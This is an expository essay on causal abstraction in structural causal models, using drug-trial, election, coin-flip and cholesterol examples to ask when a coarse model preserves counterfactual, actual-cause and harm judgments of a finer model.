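# Whether causal abstraction preserves judgments about counterfactuals, actual causes and harm

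## What does it mean for a coarse causal model to preserve the judgments of a finer one?

A causal model is a mathematical description of how some features of a system depend on others and what would change if someone intervened. People describe the same system at different levels of detail. A political scientist can model an election as 99 individual decisions or as the behaviour of three blocs of voters, and an economist can track consumption, investment, government spending and trade separately or combine them into gross domestic product. Causal abstraction is the study of when the less detailed description faithfully summarises the more detailed one.

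A coarse causal model is usually considered faithful to a finer one if changing the finer model and then summarising the result gives the same answer as making the corresponding change in the coarse model. But many judgments that people care about depend on more than the results of actions. Whether a drug harmed a patient, or an advertisement caused an election defeat, depends on what would have happened in the same case without the drug or the advertisement, and sometimes on how the outcome came about. Whether a coarse model that correctly predicts the results of actions also preserves these judgments is a separate question.

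### Causal models, contexts and interventions

The standard formal tool is the structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it as having four parts: background (exogenous) variables, whose values the model takes as given; variables whose values are determined inside the model; an equation for each of these inner variables, which computes its value from background variables and other inner variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. Most of this literature rules out causal loops, so a full setting of the background variables, known as a context, determines everything else. In a medical model, a context fixes everything about one patient that matters to the outcome.

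The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. Four background variables record whether the gas is connected, where the knob stands (from 0 to 3), whether someone presses the igniter and whether there is meat on the grill. Three equations do the rest:

- gas level = gas connected × knob
- flame = gas level × igniter
- how well done the meat is = flame × meat on

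In one context, the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, someone presses the igniter and the meat is on. The equations then give a gas level of 3, a flame of 3 and well-done meat.

An intervention sets chosen variables to chosen values from outside and leaves all the other equations unchanged. In the encyclopedia's example, somebody might pour kerosene into the grill and light it with a match. To set the flame to low, one replaces the flame's equation with flame = 1. The meat then comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because the change affects only variables that depend on the flame. Someone who merely saw a low flame, however, would infer that the gas was low too, and probably that the knob was at 1.

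### Three kinds of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three kinds: questions about seeing, doing and imagining. Bareinboim and colleagues ask all three kinds about one invented medical example and get sharply different answers.

In the example, a quarter of the population has a natural resistance to a disease. A drug saves every resistant patient and kills every patient without resistance. Without the drug, 70 percent of resistant patients and 30 percent of the others survive. Nearly all resistant people have hypertension, and no one else does. Physicians give the drug to 90 percent of patients with hypertension and 10 percent of those without it.

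In the records, 74 percent of the treated survived, against 32 percent of the untreated, because physicians tended to prescribe the drug to the people it helps. If a health official gave it to everybody, which would replace the physicians' prescribing rule with a constant, 25 percent would survive. If the official withheld it from everybody, 40 percent would survive. The drug therefore looks beneficial in the records, but giving it to everybody results in lower survival than giving it to nobody. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) shows that one background variable is enough to produce the same reversal, using the example of a clinic that reserves one treatment for its oldest patients. None of those patients recovers under either treatment, so the one they get looks useless in the data, although it would give the better recovery rate if every patient received it.

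Questions of the imagining kind look back at cases that have already run their course. Some patients went without the drug and died. Would it have saved them? *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) sets out the standard procedure, which has three steps:

1. Use the evidence about the case to update the probabilities of the contexts it could have been.
2. Replace the equation for the variable that one imagines to have been different.
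3. Solve the equations again with the updated probabilities.

Untreated patients who died make up 48.3 percent of the population in the example. The drug would have saved only the resistant ones among them, who are 1.05 percent of the population, so about 2 percent of these deaths were avoidable. The same procedure shows that roughly 89 percent of the untreated patients who survived would have died on the drug.

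When the context is fully known, the first step drops out. One keeps the context, changes one equation and solves again, as in the grill: had the flame been low, with everything else about that evening as it was, the meat would have been rare. The context is what makes this a claim about the same case. In symbols, the probability that the outcome would be y under intervention x and also y′ under intervention x′ is

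P(Yₓ = y, Yₓ′ = y′) = the total probability of all contexts u in which Yₓ(u) = y and Yₓ′(u) = y′.

A controlled experiment never samples from the joint distribution of a patient's outcomes with and without the drug, since each patient either takes it or doesn't. As Pearl notes in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), nobody can re-run an experiment on people who took a drug to see how they would have fared without it. A fully specified model does give an answer, which raises the question of whether the answer stays the same when the model is replaced with a simpler one.

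### A fine model, a coarse model and two routes between them

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example in which 99 voters decide for or against a proposition, and the campaign for it can air either, both or neither of two advertisements. The fine causal model has a variable for each advertisement, each vote and the vote total. Its background variables determine whether each advertisement runs and how each voter responds to each combination of them.

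The coarse model groups the voters into three blocs of 33, which might be older wealthy voters, soccer moms and young singles. Given the advertisements, everyone in a bloc has the same probability of voting yes. The coarse model keeps the two advertisements, replaces each bloc's 33 votes with the number in favour, and replaces the overall total with a variable that records only who won. Each bloc's 33 vote variables form a cluster.

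Two functions connect the models. The abstraction map, τ, maps each complete state of the fine model to a state of the coarse one. In the voting example, it adds up the votes in each bloc and records the winner. The intervention map, ω, maps each permitted intervention on the fine model to an intervention on the coarse one. Beckers and Halpern at first permit only interventions on the advertisements. The advertisements appear in both models, so ω leaves these interventions unchanged.

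Suppose now that the campaign runs the first advertisement and holds back the second. There are two routes to a coarse result. One can intervene in the fine model, work out all 99 votes and then summarise: say 21, 17 and 14 votes in favour, which makes 52 and a win. Or one can translate the intervention with ω, apply it to the coarse model and read the bloc totals and the winner straight off its equations. The coarse model counts as a summary of the fine one only if both routes end in the same place. Where the comparison is between probabilities, the condition is that for every permitted intervention i and every coarse state v,

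P_coarse(v after ω(i)) = P_fine(all fine states that τ takes to v, after i).

Zennaro (2022), in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, reviewed the main definitions of abstraction and found that they allow quite different maps but all impose this condition, exactly or approximately. Where it holds only approximately, the distance between the two results measures the error, as in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026). The definitions also differ in how closely the two routes must agree. Exact transformation, which Rubenstein and colleagues defined in 2017 and Beckers and Halpern take as their starting point, requires only equal probabilities. A context-by-context match is stricter. For example, *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) requires the two models to coincide for every setting of the background variables.

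A poorly chosen summary can easily make the coarse model disagree with the finer one. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, imagine a food scientist who wants to replace the carbohydrate, fat and protein in a dish with one number, its calories, computed as 4 per gram of carbohydrate, 9 per gram of fat and 4 per gram of protein. Ten grams of fat and 22.5 grams of protein both come to 90 calories. If they affect body weight differently, an equation whose only dietary input is calories cannot predict both effects correctly. Beckers and Halpern warn more generally against merging variables into their sum when different settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

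The list of permitted interventions matters as much as the maps do. Beckers and Halpern point out that making voter 3 vote yes in the fine model has no clear counterpart in the coarse one, since the bloc's total still depends on the other 32 members. Setting all 33 votes of a bloc does have a clear counterpart, because it fixes the total, and they permit interventions of that sort. But we can ask whether the proposition would have passed had voter 3 alone voted the other way only in the fine model. Any summary loses some questions in this way. The harder cases are the questions we can ask in both models.

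### Why this matters for values

People's values are about coarse things, such as other people, trees and money, and hardly ever about molecules. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, uses this observation to pose a problem about artificial intelligence, though it would arise for anyone trying to serve another person's values while using a different picture of the world. He models a person as an agent with a causal model of the world and a utility function over that model's variables. Most of these variables are latent, meaning that the agent infers them and never observes them directly, but it still cares about their true values. Someone who wants strangers to be happy wants them to actually be happy, including strangers they will never meet.

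The pointers problem is to say which functions of which variables, in the world or in somebody else's model of it, correspond to the variables a person cares about. Sometimes none do, as when a person cares about the happiness of ghosts. Wentworth argues that an AI trying to help may predict badly if it adopts the person's model, but if it uses a better model of its own, the things the person values may not be defined in it.

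An abstraction map could be part of an answer, at least where the person's model is a coarse summary of the better one. The map τ then specifies which detailed states count as a stranger being happy. For the agent in Wentworth's essay, it would be enough for the two models to agree about the results of actions. That agent ranks its options by expected utility, and if utility is a function of the coarse variables, an action's expected utility depends only on the probabilities of coarse outcomes after it.

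Harm does not obviously fit that pattern. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines the harm an action does by comparing its outcome with what a default action would have produced in the same circumstances. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using both causation and counterfactuals, in causal models that include a utility for each outcome and a default utility. In the drug example, treating everyone instead of no one would kill 22.5 percent of the population, who would otherwise have lived, and save 7.5 percent, who would otherwise have died. A trial that reports survival rates of 25 percent with the drug and 40 percent without it gives the net loss of 15 points, which would be the same if the drug killed 15 percent and saved nobody. Anyone who gives special weight to the people a policy kills, beyond their effect on the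 average, needs to know which is the case. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) places harm among the imagining questions and concludes that observational data cannot determine how large it is without further assumptions.

Blame and responsibility seem to belong in the same group, and Bareinboim and colleagues list both among the practical uses of counterfactual explanation. People can dispute whether decisions should depend on such judgments at all, but if someone's values do involve them, restating those values in a new model requires more than correctly predicting the consequences of actions.

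### Three standards of preservation

The weakest standard worth testing is an interventional match, which requires the two models to give the same probabilities over coarse outcomes for every permitted intervention. In the election, both models must assign the same probability to the proposition passing if the campaign runs the first advertisement, and likewise if it runs neither.

To match on counterfactuals, two models must agree on the joint probabilities of what would happen under several interventions in the same case. For example, they must agree on how likely it is that the proposition passes with the first advertisement and would have failed without it. Xia and Bareinboim assess abstractions separately on observational, interventional and counterfactual probabilities. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) goes further by allowing a coarse model to count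 as an abstraction for one query even if it gives wrong answers to others. A claim that a model "preserves counterfactuals" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which counterfactuals.

The remaining standard is that the two models agree about actual causes, the events that brought about a particular outcome in a particular case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example that shows why this needs a separate standard. Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window. Billy was ready to throw if she did not, and his rock would also have broken it. Suzy's throw caused the window to break even though the window would have broken without it, so asking whether the outcome would have been different without an event is not enough to identify the cause. Definitions such as Halpern and Pearl's give the intuitive verdict by holding some variables, here Billy's not throwing, at their actual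 values while varying the candidate cause. The verdict then depends on what happened at intermediate points and on which variables the model contains, and a coarser model may omit those variables.

Comparing such verdicts also requires specifying two things that comparing probabilities does not. Because a verdict about causes concerns one case, the first is which coarse context represents a given fine context. The second is which fine events a coarse event represents. For example, "the young singles cast 14 votes in favour" covers every way of choosing 14 voters out of 33. To preserve the fine model's verdicts, the coarse model should 1) include as a cause the counterpart of each cause in the fine model, where a counterpart exists, and 2) not add causes that have no basis in the fine model.

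## If two models agree on every experiment, do they agree on what would have happened?

Two causal models can give the same probabilities for the result of every possible experiment and still differ on whether a treatment ever killed anyone. The definition of abstraction that much later work builds on compares only the results of experiments, so such a pair satisfies it.

### Exact transformation

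*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives conditions under which two models with different levels of detail can count as models of the same system. Each model comes with a list of permitted interventions, which can leave out those that nobody could carry out. In a room with two light bulbs and no access to the switch, for example, someone can remove either bulb or both but can't turn them on. Each permitted intervention, including doing nothing, leads to a probability distribution over outcomes. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine one if, for every permitted fine intervention, the two routes from the previous section lead to the same distribution over coarse outcomes. The intervention map ω must also match every permitted coarse intervention to at least one permitted fine one, so that there is some way to carry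 it out. Finally, ω must preserve order. If one fine intervention adds to another, as when someone removes the second bulb after the first, the coarse counterpart of the larger intervention must include everything in the counterpart of the smaller.

This is enough to rule out some summaries that scientists have used. Researchers once assigned patients to diets that changed their total cholesterol, and got contradictory results about heart disease. On the current view, LDL cholesterol raises the risk and HDL cholesterol lowers it, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects. No model with only the total can be an exact transformation of a model with both types.

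But the definition covers only one intervention at a time, so it doesn't compare what happens to a patient under treatment with what would have happened to the same patient without it.

### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Let X be 1 if a patient gets a treatment and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the patient survives and 0 if the patient dies. U stands for everything else about the patient that is relevant to survival. It is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independent of X. In model A, Y = U. In model B, Y = X xor U, which is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1.

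| Coin | Model A, untreated | Model A, treated | Model B, untreated | Model B, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | dies | dies | dies | survives |
| U = 1 | survives | survives | survives | dies |

In model A the treatment affects nobody. In model B it reverses everyone's outcome.

Whether everybody gets the treatment or nobody does, half of the patients survive in both models. If nobody intervenes, half of the treated and half of the untreated survive in both. Intervening on survival itself doesn't affect X in either model. With two variables of two values each, there are nine possible interventions, including doing nothing, and the models give the same distribution after every one of them. Let τ leave every state unchanged and ω leave every intervention unchanged. The conditions on ω hold trivially, so A and B are exact transformations of each other.

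The patients whom the treatment kills are those who would survive without it and die with it. Their share of the population is P(Y₀ = 1, Y₁ = 0), which is 0 in model A and 1/2 in model B. Now suppose a treated patient has died. Without the treatment, this patient would certainly have died in model A but certainly have survived in model B.

A continuous range of models also lies between the two. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, start from a model like A, in which half of the population has a good outcome and half has a bad one, with or without treatment. They then change a share ε from each half so that the treatment helps one group and harms the other. The gains and losses cancel, so all experiments give the same results for any ε below 1/2.

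A and B are equally detailed, so neither summarises the other, but the same problem arises when both summarise a more detailed model. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that exact transformations can be chained, so if B is an exact transformation of some detailed model of the body, A is too. A then passes the same test as B, even though A wrongly implies that no one is harmed.

### How much room do experiments leave?

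Let p0 be the survival rate without treatment and p1 the survival rate with it. A randomised trial estimates these two numbers. Everyone whom the treatment would kill survives without it, so their share is at most p0. They all die with it, so their share is also at most 1 − p1. And if survival is lower with treatment than without, the treatment must kill at least the difference. Therefore

max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1).

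Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, used linear programming to derive these bounds for the share of people for whom an exposure is both necessary and sufficient for an outcome (death, in the version above). They also showed that nobody can tighten the bounds without further assumptions. In the coin example, both survival rates are 1/2, so the bounds are 0 and 1/2. Model A is at one bound and model B is at the other.

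The distance between the bounds always equals the smallest of the four rates p0, 1 − p0, p1 and 1 − p1, so the coin example is the worst possible case. If one patient in a thousand dies in each arm of a trial, the share harmed is uncertain by only 0.1 percentage points, but the treatment could still have caused none of the deaths among the treated or all of them.

This matters in court. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often held someone responsible for an injury only if the exposure at least doubled the risk. If nothing confounds the comparison, a more than doubled risk shows that a victim would probably have escaped the injury without the exposure. A smaller increase doesn't show that the victim would probably have been injured anyway. In model B the treatment leaves the risk of death unchanged, but every treated patient who died would have lived without it.

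Model B may look contrived because it needs harm and benefit to cancel exactly. Researchers often assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2024) makes this assumption. Faithfulness excludes model B, where X affects Y but is independent of it. But the drug in the previous section lowers survival from 40 percent to 25 percent if everyone takes it, and faithfulness doesn't determine what share of people it harms. Those two rates are compatible with any share from 15 to 40 percent, and the true share in that example is 22.5 percent.

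Records of what people chose can narrow the range when combined with a trial. In the drug example, 7.5 percent of the population took the drug and died, and 22.7 percent went without it and survived. Anyone whom the drug would kill must be in one of these two groups, so the share harmed is at most 30.2 percent. Under the physicians' actual practice, 55.8 percent of the population died, whereas 75 percent would die if everybody took the drug. The extra deaths can only be among people whom the drug would kill, so the share harmed is at least 19.2 percent. In the coin example the records add nothing, because the treatment is independent of everything else about the patient.

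An assumption can determine the share harmed exactly. If the drug never saved anybody, that share would be p0 − p1, or 15 percent. Tian and Pearl give a test that can refute assumptions of this sort, and this one fails. The drug must have saved someone, because 60 percent would die if nobody took it, but only 55.8 percent died under the physicians' practice.

Information about patients helps too. If the coin in the example were a gene that doctors could test for, a trial that reported its results by gene would separate the two models, since treated patients with U = 1 all survive in model A and all die in model B. *What's the Harm?* (2022) and *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) both use patients' baseline characteristics to tighten the bounds, but usually still end up with a range. *What's the Harm?* also warns against calling a change harmless because its average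 effect is zero. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) starts from Tian and Pearl's bounds and narrows the range with partial knowledge of the causal graph.

All of this applies to people who have to learn from data. Someone who already has a complete fine model can calculate the exact share harmed from it, but the definition of exact transformation doesn't involve comparing that share with the one in the coarse model.

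### The causal hierarchy theorem

The coin example is typical of structural causal models. Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which says that for almost all such models, observational probabilities do not determine the probabilities after interventions. It also says that for almost any model there is another that gives the same probabilities after every intervention but different counterfactual probabilities.

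"Almost all" is a technical term here. Exceptions exist, but they form a set of measure zero. In the trial, the possible pairs of p0 and p1 form a square. The trial determines the share harmed only where the bounds meet, and they meet only on the edges of the square, where everybody survives or everybody dies in one arm. The edges have no area, so a point chosen uniformly at random from the square has probability zero of landing on them.

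A standard complaint about claims of this kind is that they depend on the measure one picks, so Ibeling and Icard proved a version that uses topology instead. In their version, the set of experimental results that would settle every counterfactual is "meager", which means small in a sense that doesn't involve probability. Their proof generalises the trick with ε. The generalised trick works whenever, among the people who would not take the treatment of their own accord, each outcome has some chance of occurring both with the treatment and without it.

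The topological version also implies that no statistical test could confirm that we are dealing with an exception, even with unlimited data from every conceivable experiment. The same is true of any assumption strong enough to justify arbitrary counterfactual conclusions from experiments. Such an assumption needs other support, such as knowledge of the mechanism.

The simplest exceptions are fully deterministic models. If only one context is possible, each intervention has one certain outcome, and listing those outcomes answers every counterfactual question. Neither theorem shows how often the models scientists use are exceptions, since both are about the space of all mathematically possible models. They also don't establish how large the disagreement is, and it can be small for rare outcomes.

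Xia and Bareinboim extended the theorem to abstraction. They conclude that a coarse model that matches a fine one on interventional probabilities will almost never match it on counterfactual ones unless it is constrained further. They warn that a neural network can fit its training data perfectly and still be wrong about the kinds of question that the data don't cover.

### Unrelated models that pass the test

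Beckers and Halpern have a more basic complaint about exact transformation, which is that any two causal models can be made exact transformations of each other. This happens if one context in each model has probability 1, the only permitted intervention is doing nothing, and the abstraction map from each model sends every state to the single state that occurs in the other. For example, a model of a gas grill with well-done meat on it and a model of an election that the proposition wins by 52 votes to 47 can be exact transformations of each other.

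They say this happens because the coarse model can behave in any way in contexts that never produce an outcome with positive probability. If few contexts do produce one, or few interventions are permitted, the definition barely constrains the coarse model.

The coin example is harder to dismiss as a degenerate set-up that nobody would choose, because it permits all nine interventions and gives each result of the coin a probability of 1/2. Allowing more experiments is therefore not enough to fix the problem. Beckers and Halpern's first remedy is to require the two models to match for every probability distribution over the fine model's contexts. They call this a uniform transformation, and the next section discusses it.

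*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) disputes this complaint. The basic objects in its framework are probabilities and causal kernels, which give the probabilities that follow an intervention. There are no underlying equations, so it makes no sense there to define abstraction by the equations alone. This position is coherent, but it makes models A and B the same object and leaves no answer to the question of how many patients the treatment kills. Answering that question requires a richer description of the world.

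### Later definitions and learning methods

Much of the later work keeps the interventional test. Schooltink and Zennaro say they assess abstractions only on questions about seeing and doing. They measure an abstraction's error as the largest distance between the two routes' distributions, over all choices of what to intervene on and what to observe. That error is zero between models A and B. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) describes interventional consistency as the requirement that relates models at different levels of detail, and *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) explains faithful abstraction by the same two routes through τ and ω.

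*Learning Consistent Causal Abstraction Networks* (2026) presents a method that learns abstractions from Gaussian distributions and needs neither interventional data nor knowledge of the causal graphs. By the hierarchy theorem, such a method has to rely on its assumptions even to predict the results of interventions correctly.

Some definitions of abstraction can require a match on counterfactual probabilities, including Xia and Bareinboim's and the one in their later *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*. But a method that scores candidates only by their interventional error gives models A and B the same score, even when B is true. If it breaks the tie in favour of the model with fewer causal arrows, it will choose A, in which the treatment never hurt anybody.

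## Which definitions of abstraction carry counterfactuals over?

The two models in the coin example count as exact transformations of each other because the test uses only one probability distribution, in which the coin is fair. Suppose the coin in model B, where treatment reverses everybody's outcome, always lands on 0. Everybody then survives with treatment and dies without it. No distribution over model A's contexts can reproduce this, because in model A survival never depends on treatment.

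Beckers and Halpern turn this into a stricter definition. A coarse model is a uniform transformation of a fine one if, for every probability distribution over the fine model's contexts, there is a distribution over the coarse model's contexts that makes the coarse model an exact transformation of the fine one, with the same maps τ and ω every time. Model A therefore isn't a uniform transformation of model B if the maps leave everything unchanged. Under those maps, model B isn't a uniform transformation of model A either, because if the coin in model A always lands on 0, everybody dies with or without treatment, but in model B anyone who dies with the treatment would survive without it.

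### A match in every context

It sounds hopeless to check a condition for every possible distribution, but Beckers and Halpern prove that it comes down to something simpler. A coarse model is a uniform transformation of a fine one exactly when there is a context map, τ_U, that sends each fine context to a coarse context and satisfies

τ(M_fine(u, i)) = M_coarse(τ_U(u), ω(i))

for every fine context u and every permitted intervention i. Here M(u, i) is the complete state that a model reaches in context u after intervention i. This is a context-by-context match.

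To get from distributions to contexts, one can give a single fine context u probability 1. The outcome of every permitted intervention is then certain in the fine model, so for each intervention, the coarse contexts that give the corresponding outcome must have total probability 1 under the matching coarse distribution. If the permitted interventions are countable, the coarse contexts that give the right outcome for all of them also have total probability 1, so at least one exists and can be chosen as τ_U(u). Conversely, given a context map, one can give each coarse context the total probability of the fine contexts that map to it, and the two models then agree after every permitted intervention.

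In the election example, a fine context fixes how each of the 99 voters would respond to each of the four combinations of advertisements. The corresponding coarse context fixes how many votes each bloc would cast for each combination. For example, in one context the three blocs cast 21, 17 and 14 votes in favour with the first advertisement, a total of 52 and a win, and 19, 16 and 13 without it, a total of 48 and a loss. A single coarse context must contain both sets of totals, so someone who has only the coarse model can still work out that, in that context, the proposition would have failed without the advertisement.

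The same reasoning works for probabilities. Let the coarse distribution be the image of the fine one under τ_U, so that each coarse context gets the total probability of the fine contexts that map to it. For permitted interventions i and j and coarse states v and w,

P_coarse(v after ω(i), and w after ω(j))

= P_fine(contexts u where M_coarse(τ_U(u), ω(i)) = v and M_coarse(τ_U(u), ω(j)) = w)

= P_fine(contexts u where τ(M_fine(u, i)) = v and τ(M_fine(u, j)) = w).

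The first step uses the definition of the image and the second uses the theorem. The same argument applies to three or more interventions, so all joint counterfactuals over permitted interventions match. If the permitted interventions include doing nothing, this also covers questions that start from what actually happened, such as how many of the treated patients who died would have lived without the treatment.

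The condition on the coarse distribution matters because a uniform transformation relates the equations of two models. It guarantees only that a suitable coarse distribution exists, not that the coarse model has it. For example, a fine and a coarse model might have the same equations and the same four contexts, one for each kind of patient: those who survive whatever happens, those who die whatever happens, those who survive only with the treatment and those who survive only without it. Each model is then a uniform transformation of the other. But if the patients in the fine model are split evenly between the last two kinds, and those in the coarse model between the first two, the fine model behaves like model B and the coarse one like model A. Xia and Bareinboim notice this gap and require the coarse distribution to be the image of the fine one.

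### When the intervention map changes the question

A perfect match between two models can be uninformative if the intervention map translates a question about one into a different question about the other. Beckers and Halpern show this with two models that each have two variables, which we can think of as a switch and a lamp. In the first model, the lamp is on whenever the switch is on. In the second, separate background variables determine the switch and the lamp, and neither affects the other. The permitted interventions on the first model are turning the switch on and turning it off. The permitted interventions on the second are turning the switch and lamp on together and turning them off together.

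Let τ leave every state unchanged, and let ω translate "turn the switch on" as "turn both the switch and the lamp on". The outcomes match in every context and in both directions, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other. All the joint counterfactuals over permitted interventions also match. However, "the lamp would have been off if the switch had been off" has become "the lamp would have been off if the switch and the lamp had both been off", which is trivially true of any lamp.

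They fix this by calculating ω from τ. An intervention sets some variables to chosen values, and τ maps all the states with those values to a set of coarse states. If that set contains exactly the coarse states in which certain coarse variables have certain values, the corresponding coarse intervention sets those variables to those values. Otherwise, there is no corresponding coarse intervention. Fixing all 33 votes of a bloc therefore has a coarse counterpart, but making voter 3 vote yes has none, because it rules out a bloc total of 0 without determining the total. In the lamp example, τ changes nothing, so ω can't change anything either. Turning on the switch alone then lights the lamp in one model but not in the other, so the models don't match.

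In another of their examples, the coarse model contains more than the fine one. Suppose a coarse election model has an extra variable for whether a coup is under way. Without a coup it behaves just like the fine model, and with a coup it behaves in some arbitrary way. The fine model has no coups, so τ always sets the extra variable to "no coup", and the coarse model counts as a uniform transformation of the fine one. Yet the coarse model also determines how the vote would have gone during a coup, and nothing in the fine model supports those counterfactuals.

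A τ-abstraction rules out both problems. It requires that τ determine which fine and coarse interventions correspond, that every coarse state be the summary of some fine state, and that every coarse context be the image of some fine context. By the last condition, if the coarse model allows for people whom a treatment would kill, the fine model does too.

### Strong and constructive abstraction

A τ-abstraction still requires someone to choose which interventions are permitted. Strong abstraction removes this choice by requiring that the permitted interventions include all those on the coarse model and all those on the fine model for which τ determines a counterpart.

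This requirement is hard to meet, as Beckers and Halpern show with an object in the earth's gravitational field. The fine model has the object's mass, velocity and height, and the coarse model has only its kinetic and potential energy. A 1-kilogram object moving at 1 metre per second at a height of 1 metre has 0.5 joules of kinetic energy and 9.81 joules of potential energy. Doubling the mass doubles both. But fixing the mass still allows any combination of energies, since velocity and height can take any value, so the corresponding coarse intervention is to do nothing. Without any intervention, the kinetic energy in a single coarse context would then have to be both 0.5 and 1 joule.

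They restore the τ-abstraction by permitting only two sorts of intervention on the fine model: doing nothing, and setting mass, velocity and height all at once. This does little for counterfactuals, because setting all three variables fixes both energies and leaves no variable to respond. The only counterfactuals that carry over are of the form "if the energies had been such and such, they would have been such and such". They call the result sensible and useful, and it may be for describing the object. But one can't tell whether a claim of preservation is worth anything without knowing which interventions are permitted.

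Overlapping coarse variables cause a different difficulty. In another of their examples, the fine model is a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels, and the coarse model counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the two counts can differ by at most 2,500. Setting the upper count to 5,000, for example, forces the left count to be at least 2,500. Intervening on one count alone therefore makes no sense, although both are ordinary variables in the coarse model.

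Constructive abstraction avoids such overlaps. It is a strong abstraction in which each coarse variable has its own cluster of fine variables, and τ computes the coarse variable's value from that cluster alone. An extra cluster can hold fine variables that the coarse model drops. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most common form in practice, and say that the election example becomes constructive if we permit enough interventions.

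They also show that averaging can produce a constructive abstraction. Suppose that two shops advertise. A euro spent by the first shop raises its own sales by 2 euros and the other's by 1. A euro spent by the second raises its own sales by 3 and leaves the other's unchanged. Every euro raises total sales by 3, so

average sales = 3 × average advertising + average of all other influences.

The context map here averages the background variables. For any month, the coarse model is right about what average sales would have been with a smaller average budget, whichever shop cut its budget. If a euro from the second shop raised total sales by 5 instead, no equation relating the averages would hold.

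Beckers and Halpern conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive, apart from some technical exceptions, but did not prove it. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) construct strong abstractions that spread each coarse variable over fine variables it shares with other coarse variables. Lorenz and Tull allow interventions besides setting variables to fixed values, so their examples don't settle the conjecture.

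### Checking one question at a time

Each of these definitions applies to a pair of models as a whole, whereas Xia and Bareinboim define consistency question by question. A coarse question might be how likely patients are to recover if they all get the treatment. The coarse model is consistent with the fine one for that question if its probability for the answer equals the total probability, in the fine model, of all the answers that τ maps to it. Questions about seeing, doing and imagining form three layers, and the coarse model is consistent on a layer if it is consistent for every question in that layer that concerns whole clusters.

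Their main example is a cancer drug that patients take in two doses, a month apart. Half of the patients come from a wealthy background. Of these, 80 percent take the first dose, and 80 percent of those who took it take the second. In every other case, the chance of taking a dose is 20 percent. Taking both doses raises a wealthy patient's chance of recovery from 10 to 90 percent. The other patients recover 10 percent of the time, whichever doses they take.

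Overall, 34 percent of patients take both doses, and almost all of them are wealthy. About 85.3 percent of these patients recover. If everybody took both doses, only 50 percent would recover.

Suppose researchers drop wealth and combine the doses into one variable, "treated", which means that the patient took both. They build a coarse model with unrelated background variables for treatment and recovery, and fit it to the records. It matches the fine model on every observational question. But if everybody were treated, the recovery rate would be 85.3 percent in the coarse model and 50 percent in the fine model. Xia and Bareinboim conclude that the coarse model is a suitable abstraction for observational questions but not for questions about interventions.

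In the fine model, 5 percent of patients would recover without the treatment but not with it. A coarse model could match the records and the results of every trial and still give any figure from 0 to 10 percent, by the bounds of Tian and Pearl.

### When does a matching coarse model exist?

Sometimes no coarse model can match the fine one. Xia and Bareinboim simplify the cholesterol case by making HDL and LDL each either high or low. People with high LDL and low HDL have a 90 percent chance of heart disease, and all others have a 10 percent chance. A variable for total cholesterol has the same value for high LDL with low HDL as for low LDL with high HDL, since exactly one type is high in each. Setting total cholesterol to that value would have to give both a 90 percent and a 10 percent chance of heart disease.

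Their abstract invariance condition rules out such mergers. If two fine states have the same summary, feeding either one into a cluster's equations must give results that also share a summary, in every context.

Subtracting HDL from LDL works in this simple version, though it is a little odd biologically. The difference is the same when both are high as when both are low, and the risk is 10 percent in both cases. With continuous cholesterol levels, choosing how to combine the two would take more care.

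The condition is exactly what a full match needs. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a coarse model that matches on every counterfactual exists if and only if the fine model, or another model with the same counterfactual probabilities, satisfies it. They also show how to build the coarse model:

1. Keep the fine model's contexts and their probabilities.
2. For each coarse variable, take any fine input values that have the right summaries.
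3. Put them into the fine equations for that variable's cluster and summarise the result.

The condition ensures that the choice in the second step makes no difference. In the drug example, the resulting coarse model has the correct recovery rate of 50 percent if everybody is treated. Because it keeps the original contexts, it also has the correct share of patients who would recover only without the treatment, which is 5 percent.

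The procedure requires a complete fine model, which scientists rarely have. If the condition fails, a coarse counterfactual has no single answer until someone decides how the coarse event would have come about. Projected abstractions address this case.

### What happens to the variables that a coarse model drops

Xia and Bareinboim also prove that consistency on the counterfactual layer coincides with constructive abstraction, with two qualifications that are easy to miss.

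If two models are consistent on every counterfactual, neither may be a constructive abstraction of the other, but there are versions of them with the same counterfactual probabilities for which one is. The original models can fail this test because the fine model has contexts of probability zero that correspond to nothing in the coarse model, or because the coarse model has contexts that no fine context maps to. Neither mismatch affects any probability. The mismatches could matter, though, to someone who wants a verdict about a case that the model treats as possible but gives probability zero.

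A larger difference is how they treat dropped variables. In the appendix to their paper, they put these variables in the extra cluster, as Beckers and Halpern do, but allow interventions only on clusters that the coarse model keeps, so they never test what happens when someone intervenes on a dropped variable. They call the omitted interventions contrived and inconsequential because the remaining ones already cover everything that can happen in the coarse model.

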